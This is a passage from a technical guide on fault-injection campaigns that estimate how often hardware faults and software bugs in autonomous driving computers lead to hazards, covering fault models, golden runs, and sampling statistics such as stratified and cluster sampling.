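The most defensible approach is to simulate the backup system too, with traffic behind the car, and judge those runs by the same rules as the others. Testers who have no model of the backup can report software crashes separately to show how much their results depend on assuming that the backup works.

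A simple count also treats all hazards as equally serious, even when the people in the car would not. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) describes two runs of the same scenario, in which another vehicle cuts in. In one run, a severe collision forces the car to stop. In the other, the vehicles collide at a lower relative speed and the car continues to its destination.

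If each hazard were weighted by its severity, the total would no longer be a probability, and multiplying it by a fault rate would no longer give the number of hazards per hour. It is clearer to calculate a separate factor for each kind of outcome, as the STAFI study does for following too closely, leaving the lane, forward collisions and side collisions. These factors don't add up to an overall one, because a single run can contain several hazards. In many of the openpilot runs, the car left its lane and then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to get back. An overall factor should count each of those runs once.

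### Runs without faults

A golden run is a run with no injected faults. One is often enough for an ordinary program, but closed-loop driving simulations can vary between runs even without faults. Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 scenarios ten times each in the widely used CARLA driving simulator, without changing the scenario or the driving software. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number or type of safety violations changed between runs, and collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable. The differences grew during a run but nearly always began in its first few moments, which suggests that they came from how the simulator sets up the scenario. An earlier study, *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), also found that CARLA runs varied significantly with identical starting conditions and events.

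A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave inconsistent results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but those tests had no pedestrians or cyclists. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), between 1% and 5% of tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the definition of failure. The researchers discarded those tests, which was reasonable for training a model to select tests. Discarding them would be a mistake when estimating the hazard-level AVF, because the car has little margin in a scenario that sometimes ends badly without a fault, and a small fault may matter most there.

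Because of this variation, if an injected run ends in a collision and a single golden run does not, that is only weak evidence that the fault caused the collision. Testers need many golden runs, for two purposes. The first is to show the normal range of each value. *Kayotee* uses this range and an outlier test to decide whether a fault had any effect, and DriveFI's module vulnerability factor also relies on golden ranges. DriveFI used 50 golden runs per scenario. If another fault-free run varies in the same way, it has a 1 in 51 chance of coming closer to an obstacle than all 50 did, and the same chance of straying further from the lane centre. Up to 4% of harmless runs would therefore fall outside the range on at least one of the two measures.

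The second purpose is to measure how often hazards occur without any fault. If *p* is the share of injected runs with a hazard and *g* is the share of golden runs with one, the share due to the fault is roughly *p* − *g*. In the STAFI study, the car left its lane in 1% of both the golden runs and the runs with random bit flips, so the difference is zero, whereas ignoring the golden runs would give a factor of 1%. The difference is a net effect because a fault may also prevent a hazard, for example by slowing the car down.

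The background rate can be above zero even if no golden run is hazardous. None of DriveFI's 50 golden runs in each scenario was hazardous, but if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 61% chance of 50 clean runs. Testers also can't carry a background rate over from one software version or set of scenarios to another. When STAFI moved to a newer version of openpilot and used two of its four scenarios, the car no longer left its lane in any golden run.

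## Choosing which faults to inject, and at which level

Once testers have decided which runs count as hazardous, they need a fault model, which specifies what the injected fault changes, where, and for how long. The effects of a particle strike begin in a transistor, but testers can imitate them at any point between that transistor and the command to the brakes. Injecting the fault closer to the brake command makes a test faster, but testers then learn less about how many real strikes would get that far.

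### From the circuit to the camera

The most detailed simulations model a chip's individual logic gates, or its register-transfer description, which defines what every storage bit does on each clock cycle. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022), a study of chips that run neural networks, reports that register-transfer simulation is four to five orders of magnitude slower than running the same network in software. At that ratio, simulating a 60-second drive would take one to ten weeks. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes gate-level injection into a production-class GPU that took more than three million simulator hours, with a workload of small test programs rather than a driving system.

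A simulator can also leave out the gates and model only the processor's structures, such as caches and queues. This is fast enough to run a small program together with its operating system. It is faster still to run the software on a real chip and change the result of one instruction as it executes. The remaining options are to inject faults into the driving software or its inputs.

| Where the fault goes in | What it imitates | Cost | Masking that the test leaves out |
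|---|---|---|---|
| Gates or register-transfer model | A particle strike or a defect | Far too slow for whole drives | Very little |
| Processor structure | A flipped storage bit | Slow, but can run whole programs | Masking in the circuit before a stored bit changes |
| Instruction result | A wrong calculation | Close to normal speed | Everything in the processor before that result |
| Neural-network weight | Flipped bits in memory | Close to normal speed | Correction by the memory's own protection |
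| Module output | Any error that leaves a software module | Close to normal speed | Everything inside the module |
| Sensor data | A dirty, broken or misaligned sensor | Close to normal speed | Filtering inside the sensor |
| Message timing | An overloaded computer or network | Close to normal speed | Whatever normally prevents the delay |

Injecting faults at the sensor level tests how the software handles bad data but provides no information about faults in the chip. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) describes tests that fed artificially damaged images to YOLO object-detection networks running on a small NVIDIA computer. Power use stayed stable and memory use stayed within the computer's limit, so a monitor that tracks only power and memory would probably miss a faulty camera.

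Timing faults can be severe. In the *AVFI* experiments, Jha and colleagues delayed the driving network's commands to the simulated car, and traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly. The longest delay they discuss was 30 frames, or two seconds. A car at 35 miles per hour travels 31 metres in that time, so an increase is expected. The experiment doesn't show how often a real fault would cause such a delay.

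A simulation on a desktop computer can also miss delays that arise in the car's own hardware. The *FaultGene* rig therefore runs the driving software on NVIDIA Jetson embedded computers connected to a driving simulator. If an image arrives later than the perception software can tolerate, the rig counts it as a dropped frame. But using real hardware doesn't make the injected faults any closer to physical ones. The rig injects CPU bit flips with LLFI, the tool Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos used as their example of software-level injection, and their results give reason for caution about that approach.

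### Starting from live data

DriveFI and *Kayotee* use the same model for GPU faults. The injector picks an instruction that the GPU is executing and flips one or two randomly chosen bits in its result. If the instruction writes to memory, the injector flips bits in the value it writes. These flips represent particle strikes in the arithmetic units, in latches (small storage cells within the circuit) and in unprotected memory.

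A real strike might hit an arithmetic unit that is idle, or a latch whose contents the processor is about to discard. The injector never tests these cases, because each flip lands in a value that an instruction has just produced. Jha and colleagues acknowledge in both the DriveFI paper and *Kayotee* that their model leaves out masking in the circuit, the gates and the processor's structures, as well as faults in values that the program never touches.

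The results are therefore not AVFs in the strict sense. Sridharan and Kaeli, who proposed splitting the factor into layers, provide the terms for what is missing. The hardware vulnerability factor (HVF) is the share of faults in a hardware structure that become visible to the software. The program vulnerability factor (PVF) is the share of those visible faults that go on to affect the program's output. In the simplest case:

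AVF = HVF × PVF

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of flips in a GPU's latches reach the result of an instruction, and that 40% of wrong results change the program's output. The AVF is then 2%, but an injector that starts from live data would give a figure of about 40%. In DriveFI, 1.93% of single-bit injections silently corrupted data and led to a wrong actuator command. Because that is a share of wrong instruction results, the same outcome would follow from only about 0.1% of particle strikes if the invented 5% applied here too.

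Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos measured how much the injection level can change the result. They simulated four Arm processors running ten small programs. To measure the AVF, they injected 2,000 random bit flips into each of five storage structures for every pairing of processor and program, or 400,000 in all. They then injected faults into the state that software can access, to measure the PVF, and used LLFI to inject faults into the programs' own variables. For the hashing program on one of the processors, the AVF was 2.3%, the PVF was 73.0%, and the LLFI estimate was 87.4%.

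The error in the higher-level measurements varied between programs, so a designer can't rely on them to compare programs. On the same processor, they put 13 of the 45 possible pairs of programs in the wrong order, including the sorting and hashing programs. The PVF also gave the wrong main type of failure for four of the ten programs, for example silent corruption when most of the harmful faults caused crashes.

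Hardware faults reach software in several forms. The program may use wrong data, execute the wrong instruction, or apply the right instruction to the wrong register or constant. Software-level injection usually covers only wrong data, which accounted for more than 70% of the faults that reached software in one sorting program but less than 12% in one hashing program.

Some faults never pass through the program. If a program has finished writing its output to a cache and a bit flips before another device collects it, the output is wrong although every instruction ran correctly. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos call these faults "escaped". Escaped faults made up an average of 29% of the faults that the hardware did not mask, and as much as 62% in one case. A brake command waiting in a cache for the car's network hardware to send it would be exposed in the same way. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos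 also weighted the PVF by the actual mix of the other forms of fault, but this did not account for most of the differences between processors.

These errors can lead to a bad design decision. When Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos added software protection to the hashing program, its PVF fell from 73.0% to 19.2% and the LLFI figure fell from 87.4% to 26.3%. But the AVF rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, even though they didn't count the faults that the protection detected. The protected program took 2.1 times as long to run, so its data was exposed for longer, and more faults ended in crashes.

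The size of the gap won't carry over directly to a driving computer, because the programs were small and ran on simulated processors with no memory protection. But the warning applies to any injector that starts from live data. Studies of neural-network chips and GPUs show that skipped masking isn't the only problem, so testers can't treat the results as an upper limit.

### When some values are more exposed than others

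Tyagi and colleagues studied how accurate a neural network remains after a transient fault in an accelerator, a chip built to run such networks. The fault occurs in one of the chip's flip-flops, the single-bit storage cells inside its logic. They call this accuracy the chip's AVF, although a high value is good. Even for a single bit, it can be anything from 0 to 1, because a flip may make the network's answer wrong for some images and not for others.

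The usual tools choose a random weight or activation (a value that one layer of the network passes to the next), flip a bit in it, run the network, and average the accuracy over many tests. This treats every value as equally likely to have a fault. In the chip, a value is more likely to have a fault the longer it stays in a flip-flop, and ACE analysis relies on the same principle. In two small networks that Tyagi and colleagues examined, values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to have a fault than values in earlier layers, which took longer to run.

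Their correction is a weighted average:

accuracy after a fault = sum over all values *j* of p(*j*) × A(*j*)

Here A(*j*) is the network's accuracy when the fault hits value *j*, and p(*j*) is the probability that it does. If all flip-flops have the same raw fault rate, p(*j*) is the share of all pairs of a flip-flop and a clock cycle that the value occupies. For example, a chip with 1,000 flip-flops that runs for 10,000 cycles has ten million such pairs. A weight that fills 32 flip-flops for 100 cycles occupies 3,200 of them, so it receives 0.032% of the faults.

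The usual tools also get the effect of a fault wrong. When they flip a bit in a weight, every output that depends on the weight changes. In the chip, a flip-flop may hold the weight for only four uses before a new value replaces it, so the fault changes at most four outputs, and the software test overstates its effect. But the tools also leave out the control flip-flops, which direct data through the chip and don't correspond to any value in the network. A flip in one that controls the whole chip generally crashes it.

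These errors don't cancel out. Tyagi and colleagues found that transient faults reduce accuracy far more than the usual tools estimate. They used more than 2.6 billion simulated faults in a register-transfer model to check their assumptions about how the chip stores values. The lost accuracy includes crashes, which a car's backup system might handle, as well as silent errors. Still, a software-level test can clearly be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

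### What error-correcting code leaves over

DriveFI and *Kayotee* inject no faults into memory, caches or register files because Jha and colleagues assume that error-correcting code (ECC) protects them. DriveFI specifies the common version, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection). Three flips in the same word can look like one flip somewhere else, in which case the circuit "corrects" a good bit and adds a fourth error. A single parity bit, the simplest protection, misses two flips.

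Testers should check this assumption against the actual chip. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos point out that many commercial processors leave some storage unprotected, and cite a Samsung chip with no ECC.

ECC also can't detect calculation errors. If an adder produces a wrong sum, the memory calculates its check bits from that wrong sum, so a later read detects no error. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos left logic circuits out of their study because the raw failure rate of logic is typically more than a thousand times lower than that of storage cells. Leaving logic out makes sense for a chip with unprotected storage. When ECC covers most of the storage, logic and the small latches within it make up much more of the remaining risk, which is a good reason for DriveFI to concentrate on them.

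The location of a flip also determines how long it lasts. A wrong value in a register is usually gone by the next frame, unless the error gets into something the software carries forward, such as the estimated speed of a tracked vehicle. The software loads a neural network's weights into memory once and then only reads them, so a flipped weight affects every frame until something reloads the network. At 60 frames a second, a flip that lasts 20 seconds affects 1,200 frames. A particle can cause either kind of flip, but a flipped weight behaves more like a permanent fault, so testers should report the two kinds separately.

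STAFI covers this second kind by flipping bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network. It flips two bits at a time because SECDED would correct a single flip. A modern driver-assistance system has more than 53 billion possible locations for a double flip.

However, SECDED still detects two flips in the same word, so the damaged network keeps driving only if the computer doesn't act on the detected error. If the flips are in different words, the code corrects both. A protected word typically holds 64 bits of data, enough for two of the 32-bit weights in the older openpilot version that most of the tests used. In the random tests, STAFI flipped only sign bits, and each weight has one, so every pair of flips affected two weights, almost certainly in different words. The targeted search chose bits one at a time from the 100 most influential weights, so its pairs could also fall in different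 words. The results therefore apply best to memory without ECC.

Because the random tests flipped only sign bits, they also don't measure the AVF of the memory that holds the weights. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, so if every bit were equally likely to flip, 72% of flips would land in the fraction bits, where they are mostly harmless, and 25% in the exponent.

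### Software bugs

A software bug is present from the moment someone writes it, so it has no raw fault rate in FIT to multiply by an AVF. The closest equivalent is how often the conditions that trigger it arise on the road. Unlike a particle strike, which affects one chip in one car, a bug is present in every car with the same software version, and a backup computer running identical code is likely to make the same mistake.

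The easiest way to imitate a bug is to corrupt what a software module passes to the next one. Testers don't need to know what went wrong inside the module. DriveFI has 41 faults of this type. It can set the brake command to its maximum or minimum, double or halve a measured speed, remove a vehicle, or change it into a pedestrian. The corruption lasts for one scene or for 10 to 100 scenes in a row. Jha and colleagues intend these faults to represent software errors as well as hardware faults, but they acknowledge in *Kayotee* that their tool may reveal some bugs but doesn't evaluate them systematically.

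Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, examined whether corrupted values of this sort resemble the effects of real bugs. They made small changes to the source code of three widely used libraries, one each for reading XML files, compressing data and running databases. Each change, or mutation, imitated a common programming mistake, such as leaving out a function call, forgetting part of a condition or assigning the wrong value. They used 12 types of mistake that often survive testing, in the same proportions as in released software.

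The tests covered 2,957 mutations. For each one, a tool recorded everything the library wrote to memory that the calling program could reach, then compared this with a record from the original code. Lanzaro and colleagues counted only the first library call whose writes differed, because later differences might come from the calling program's reaction to the first.

The mutations corrupted more data than existing injection tools do, so Lanzaro and colleagues concluded that flipping single bits or bytes at an interface does not realistically imitate a bug. Changing only a function's return value is also unrealistic, because mutations that made a function return an error code almost always corrupted data in memory too.

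A bug in perception software might likewise give an object the wrong position, speed and type at once, though this is an extrapolation from a compression library, which has little in common with driving software. The simplest DriveFI faults change one variable and leave the rest intact. The planning software might notice that a single value doesn't fit with the others, but accept a set of wrong values that agree with each other.

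Code mutations have their own drawbacks. In 61.8% of the experiments, the mutation neither changed the output nor corrupted any data at the library's interface, even though Lanzaro and colleagues mutated only code that their test programs used. A similar rate would waste far more time in driving simulations, which take much longer than compressing a file. Testers also need the source code, which a supplier may not share. The evidence that mutations behave like real bugs is encouraging but limited. Lanzaro and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 known bugs with 24 mutations in a small safety-critical program, in which the resulting errors overlapped. When a neural network fails to recognise a cyclist because of its training, there may be no faulty line of code to imitate.

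The share of mutations that lead to a hazard is still useful for comparing modules if the mix of mistakes is realistic. It is the probability of a hazard *given that such a bug exists*, so it should stay separate from the vulnerability factor for hardware faults.

### Checking against particle beams

For hardware faults, testers can compare their injections with real particle strikes by placing a chip in a beam of neutrons or protons. This exposes the chip to every type of fault that the particles cause, with all its natural masking in effect. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) reports one such test on an NVIDIA K40 GPU with its ECC turned on. The neutron flux at the facilities used is four to seven orders of magnitude higher than at sea level, so the 15 hours of beam time were equivalent to between 17 and 17,000 years of normal operation. The uncertainty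 was still large because the experimenters had only one GPU in the beam.

Beam tests can detect errors but rarely locate the faults that caused them. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes tests of a small image-classification network on a programmable chip. The experimenters could not reconstruct how either of two output errors developed inside the system. The edge of their narrower beam may also have reached a nearby memory chip, which made it harder to tell which component was responsible. Their error rates apply only to that board, that network and the ten images they used.

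Fernandes dos Santos and Kritikakou (2022) made the comparison most relevant to cars in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*. They exposed GPUs to a neutron beam while running workloads that included the object-detection network YOLOv3, then injected faults into the same software. The rate of wrong detections in the beam was 8.66 times the rate they had estimated with single-bit flips. Injecting more complex errors, derived from register-transfer simulations, gave an estimate very close to the beam measurement.

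The gate-level study in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* helps explain why single-bit flips are an inadequate fault model. A fault in a GPU's logic can turn a result into zero, infinity or "not a number", the code for an invalid calculation. Even when the fault only flips bits in the result, it usually flips more than one.

DriveFI's GPU model therefore errs in two opposite directions. It assumes that every fault reaches the result of an instruction, which makes the chip look more vulnerable than it is. It then flips only one or two bits in that result, which probably makes the consequences look too mild. It is still unclear which effect is larger in a complete driving system. *Kayotee* lists beam tests as future work for this reason.

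Until such tests exist, the best compromise is probably to simulate the circuit in detail on short pieces of the driving software, record what kinds of wrong result its faults produce and how often, and inject those results into full drives. The factor is then a sum over the kinds of wrong result:

hazard-level AVF = sum over all kinds *k* of (share of raw faults that produce kind *k* × share of those results that lead to a hazard)

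For example, suppose that 4% of raw faults flip one bit of a result, and 0.01% of those lead to a hazard, while 6% flip several bits, and 0.1% of those lead to a hazard. The factor is 0.04 × 0.0001 + 0.06 × 0.001 = 0.000064, or 0.0064%. An injector that flips single bits in live data would give an estimate of 0.01%. This is fairly close only because two errors partly offset each other: treating every fault as if it corrupted a result raises the estimate, and leaving out multi-bit flips lowers it. The sum also has to include faults that never appear as a wrong instruction result, such as those that crash the whole chip or flip a bit in a command waiting to be sent to the brakes.

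## Running a random campaign and computing the estimate

Once testers have a hazard rule and a fault model, they can estimate the hazard-level AVF by injecting faults at random and dividing the number that lead to a hazard by the total. The hard part is deciding how many runs they need and which ones they can skip without changing the estimate.

### The procedure

Engineers call a set of injection runs a campaign. A random campaign has six steps:

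1. Carry out golden runs. Record the normal range of each value, how often hazards occur anyway, and when the computer reads and writes each piece of stored data.
2. Define the list of possible faults. Each entry combines a place, such as one bit of a register, with a moment, such as one clock cycle.
3. Draw one entry at random, giving every entry the same chance.
4. Run the simulation up to the chosen moment, inject the fault, and let the simulation continue for the full watching period.
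5. Classify the outcome, using a hazard rule fixed before the campaign began.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with a new draw each time. Divide the number of hazardous runs by the number of injections, then subtract the share of golden runs that were hazardous.

Testing every fault on the list would take too long. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, consider a program that runs for one second on a simple one-gigahertz processor and uses a megabyte of memory. The memory holds about 8.4 million bits and the run lasts a billion clock cycles, so there are 8.4 quadrillion possible bit flips. Simulating them all at the processor's real speed would take 266 million years.

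Giving every place an equal chance of being drawn in step 3 is correct only if every place has the same raw fault rate. Efody's procedure for automotive chips draws random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle, and he recommends looking for signals whose rates differ. For instance, in a gate-level circuit description, the output of an unprotected memory represents all the memory's cells, so it should be drawn more often.

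### Why one fault per run is enough

A real drive may have no faults, one, or several, but each run in the campaign has exactly one. If faults are independent and a run has λ of them on average, the probability of exactly *k* faults follows the Poisson distribution:

P(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) ÷ *k*!

For the one-second program, Schirmeier and colleagues calculated λ from published error rates for computer memory. The chance of one fault is about 1 in 7.5 trillion, and two faults are 15 trillion times less likely than one.

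The conclusion is the same for a driving computer, which runs for longer. When λ is small, two faults are λ ÷ 2 times as likely as one. With a raw rate of 500 FIT and a drive of one hour, λ is 0.0000005, so about one in four million drives with one fault has a second. Even if all these pairs of faults caused a hazard, they would add 0.000025 percentage points to the factor.

Unlike transient faults, permanent faults can accumulate. A defect in a backup computer might go unnoticed for months, until the main computer also fails. According to Efody, ISO 26262 requires analysts to separate detected faults from latent (hidden) ones for most kinds of fault, but not for transient faults, which can disappear long before they reach a safety mechanism. A campaign on permanent faults therefore needs some runs with a second fault already present.

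Injecting ten transient faults in each run to save time would estimate the probability of a hazard given ten faults, rather than given one. Testers would also struggle to tell which fault caused the hazard.

### How many runs the estimate needs

Many campaigns take their sample size from a formula that Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) published in *Statistical Fault Injection*:

*n* = *N* ÷ (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) ÷ (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

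Here *n* is the number of faults to inject, *N* is the number of faults on the list, and *e* is the acceptable margin of error. The value of *t* depends on the confidence level, and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. The share of faults that lead to the outcome is *p*. Testers do not know *p* before the campaign, so they usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

When the list is very long, the formula reduces to *n* = *t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*². For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or 9,604 runs. Making a long list even longer hardly changes the number of runs. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, applied the formula to two image-recognition networks at 99% confidence. The network with 17 million possible faults needed 16,625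 injections, and the one with 141 million needed 16,639.

A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful for rare hazards. If the true factor is 0.1%, any estimate between 0 and 1.1% is within that margin. The actual error would be smaller, because the margin is calculated for the worst case of *p* = 0.5. With a true factor of 0.1%, 9,604 runs would produce about ten hazards and a margin of 0.06 points, which is still more than 60% of the factor. With a true factor of 0.01%, the same number of runs would produce about one hazard on average, with a 38% chance of producing none.

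It makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the factor itself. If that fraction is *r*, the formula becomes:

*n* = (*t* ÷ *r*)² × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

For a factor of 0.1% and a relative error of 20%, the campaign needs (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × 999, or about 96,000 runs. At five minutes each, they would take 333 days on one simulator, or a little over three days on a hundred. A factor of 0.01% would need 960,000 runs, which would take about nine years on one simulator. Both campaigns would produce about 96 hazards, because the precision depends almost entirely on the number of hazards observed. Halving the relative error to 10% requires four times as many hazards, and so four times as many runs.

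Hazards that occur without a fault make this much worse. Suppose that 1% of golden runs are hazardous and that faults raise the rate to 1.1%. The factor is again 0.1%, but it is now a small difference between two estimated rates, each with its own uncertainty. To measure it with a relative error of 20%, testers need about two million injected runs and as many golden ones. Testers should fix whatever in the simulator or the driving software causes the background hazards, rather than discard the scenarios in which they occur.

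Testers don't know *p* in advance, but they can estimate it as they go. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues begin with a small sample, use its result as the new value of *p*, and calculate how many more faults to inject. In one example, the first 670 injections gave a failure rate of 1.32%, with a margin of error slightly above the target of one percentage point. Another 206 injections brought the estimate to 1.28% and the margin to 0.98 percentage points. The exact rate, from injecting all 17 million faults, was 1.16%. The one-step formula would have required 16,625 injections instead of 876.

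This method needs a safeguard when hazards are rare. The margin is *t* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), apart from a small correction for the length of the list. If the first sample contains no hazards, the estimates of *p* and the margin are both zero, so the campaign stops. With a true factor of 0.1%, the campaign would stop this way after 670 runs about half the time.

The precision needed also depends on the decision. Efody suggests enlarging the sample only when the margin of error is too wide to show whether the design meets its target. If 9,604 runs give an estimate of 0.1% with a margin of 0.06 percentage points, the testers can stop if the target is 0.5%, but they need more runs if it is 0.12%, which falls within the margin.

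A sample that is large enough for the whole system may be far too small for its parts. When Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues spread their 16,625 injections over the 20 layers of the smaller network, the first layer received only 27. The average margin for a single layer was 1.57 points, although the target for the whole campaign was one point. A campaign that compares a car's components needs a large enough sample for each one.

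### What a campaign with no hazards proves

If a fault leads to a hazard with probability *u*, the chance that *n* independent runs all end safely is (1 − *u*)^*n*. White, in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, a NASA paper, uses this to limit the share of faults that a system's diagnostics could be missing. The upper bound is the value of *u* that solves:

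(1 − *u*)^*n* = α

Here α is the accepted risk of being wrong. For α = 5%, the solution is very close to *u* = 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 2,400 runs produce no hazards, the 95% upper bound is 0.125%. For 5,000 runs without a hazard, the size of DriveFI's random campaign, it is 0.06%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the bound for 5,000 runs rises to 0.092%.

The bound means that if the factor were above 0.06%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of completing 5,000 runs without a hazard. It is not an estimate of the factor, whose true value could be 0.05% or zero. The bound also covers only the kinds of fault and drive that the testers sampled.

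A single hazard raises the 95% bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, which White derives by adding the probability of exactly one failure to the equation. For 5,000 runs, the bound is 0.095%. To show a factor below 0.06%, testers would have to continue to about 7,900 runs without a second hazard.

### When runs share a few scenarios

These formulas all assume independent runs, but a thousand injections into the same drive are not independent because they share the same road, traffic and margins.

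Suppose that one scenario in 20 is vulnerable. In those scenarios, 2% of faults lead to a hazard, and in the others none do, so the overall factor is 0.1%. The testers choose five scenarios at random and inject 1,000 faults in each. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five is vulnerable, so all 5,000 runs end safely. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.06%, which is below the true factor. The bound is therefore too low 77% of the time, although it should be too low at most 5% of the time. If each of the 5,000 runs had its own randomly chosen scenario, the chance of seeing no hazards would be only 0.7%.

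Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few towns, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a scenario are. It is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference, and 1 if all the runs in a scenario end the same way. In the example, ρ is only 0.019, but with 1,000 runs per scenario, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to only 250 independent ones. Spreading the same 5,000 runs over 50 scenarios would make them equivalent to about 1,700.

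The best remedy is to draw the scenario at random too. In *Estimation of coverage probabilities for dependability validation of fault-tolerant computing systems*, Constantinescu (1994) used three-stage random sampling to calculate averages and confidence intervals for fault-tolerant computers. For a car, the stages could be the scenario, the moment within it, and where the fault occurs in the computer. Each kind of scenario should come up in proportion to the time cars spend in it, because a fault is twice as likely to occur in a situation that lasts twice as long. Within each kind, testers can vary the speeds, the weather and the behaviour of other vehicles from run to run.

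Building scenarios takes work, so a campaign may have only a few dozen. The testers should then calculate the factor separately for each scenario and base the margin of error on how much those results differ. Adding more injections to the same scenarios reduces only part of the uncertainty.

### Skipping runs without biasing the result

As in ACE analysis, testers can use the golden run to rule out flips in bits that the program overwrites before reading them again. Many of the remaining faults are equivalent, because a flip has no effect until the program reads the bit, so it doesn't matter when the flip occurred.

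Schirmeier and colleagues illustrate this with nine bits of memory over 12 clock cycles, which makes 108 possible faults. The program writes eight of the bits in cycle 4 and reads them in cycle 11. For each of those bits, a flip at any of the seven moments in between has the same effect, so one run covers all seven faults. Eight runs cover 56 faults, and the other 52 are harmless.

Suppose four of the eight runs end in failure. Those four runs represent 28 of the 108 faults, so the vulnerability is 26%, not the 50% obtained by dividing four by eight.

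The distortion can be much larger when the time between writing and reading differs across data. For example, if a program reads one bit one cycle after writing it and another bit after 99 cycles, each bit needs one run. The true vulnerability is 1% if only the flip in the short-lived bit causes a failure, and 99% if only the flip in the long-lived bit does. Without weighting each run by the bit's lifetime, the estimate is 50% in both cases.

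Real programs show the same effect. For one of the small test programs that Schirmeier and colleagues examined, grouping equivalent faults reduced about 150 million possible faults to 19,553 runs. The estimated share of faults that caused a failure was 46% without weighting and 13% with it.

Testers who combine grouping with random sampling should draw faults from the full list and then look up which group each one belongs to. If they instead pick groups with equal chances, short-lived data gets too many of the draws. If three draws fall in the same group, one run is enough, but its result counts three times.

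Another correct method is to draw each group with a probability proportional to its size, and then count all the results equally. Vallero and Di Carlo (2019), in *Combining Cluster Sampling and ACE analysis to improve fault-injection based reliability evaluation*, tested this on the registers of a simulated AMD graphics processor running six programs. With grouping, covering every fault in the registers that the programs used took 164 to 2,343 times fewer runs, which made it practical to calculate the exact AVF of those registers and check the sampling methods against it. Drawing in proportion to size was more accurate than drawing groups with equal chances and weighting them afterwards, a method whose error depends on how the group sizes vary.

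If testers leave the harmless faults out of the draw altogether, they have to put them back in the final calculation:

hazard-level AVF = share of all faults that need a run × share of those runs that end in a hazard

For example, suppose that 10% of flips hit a register that the program uses, and that a quarter of those occur while the register holds data that the program will read. The testers then need to run only 2.5% of the faults. If 0.4% of those runs are hazardous, the factor is 0.025 × 0.004, or 0.01%. To measure it with a relative error of 20%, the testers need about 24,000 runs instead of 960,000. They would see about 96 hazards either way, because the skipped runs could not have produced any.

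Grouping works less well in a closed-loop simulation that varies from run to run. Two flips in the same group then have the same *probability* of causing a hazard, but one may cause it and the other may not. A single run can't determine the outcome for every flip in a large group, so it is safer to simulate each draw separately, even when several fall in the same group. Testers can still safely skip overwritten bits as long as the record of reads and writes matches the run in which they would have injected the fault.

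### Sampling each class of scene separately

Most random faults land in easy moments of a drive, when the car has plenty of room. Stratified sampling lets testers spend more of their runs on the difficult moments without exaggerating the result. They divide the scenes into classes, estimate the factor within each class, and combine the estimates according to how common the classes are on the road:

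hazard-level AVF = sum over all classes *k* of W(*k*) × p(*k*)

Here W(*k*) is the class's share of driving time and p(*k*) is the share of faults in that class that lead to a hazard. The class must be based on the situation just before the injection, since the fault may change what happens afterwards.

The table shows a campaign of 20,000 runs with invented numbers, assuming that no hazards occur without a fault.

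| Class of scene | Share of driving time | Runs | Hazards | Factor within the class | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Following another vehicle | 9% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.018% |
| Very little room to stop | 1% | 5,000 | 400 | 8% | 0.080% |

The hazard-level AVF is the sum of the last column, 0.107%. Dividing the 411 hazards by the 20,000 runs would give 2.1%, about 19 times too high, because a quarter of the runs took place in scenes that make up 1% of driving.

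The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of W(*k*)² × p(*k*) × (1 − p(*k*)) ÷ *n*(*k*) over the three classes, where *n*(*k*) is the number of runs in the class. It is 0.022 points, or about 21% of the factor. A simple random campaign would need about 84,000 runs for the same margin.

Nearly two thirds of the sum under the square root comes from the open road, where the testers saw only one hazard. They already know the factor for the tightest scenes quite precisely, so extra runs there would add little. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use a standard rule for dividing up the runs, which makes the number in each class proportional to:

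W(*k*) × √(p(*k*) × (1 − p(*k*)))

In this example, the rule assigns 57% of the runs to the open road, 26% to following and 17% to the tightest scenes. To apply the rule, testers need a rough value of p(*k*), which they can get from a small pilot campaign.

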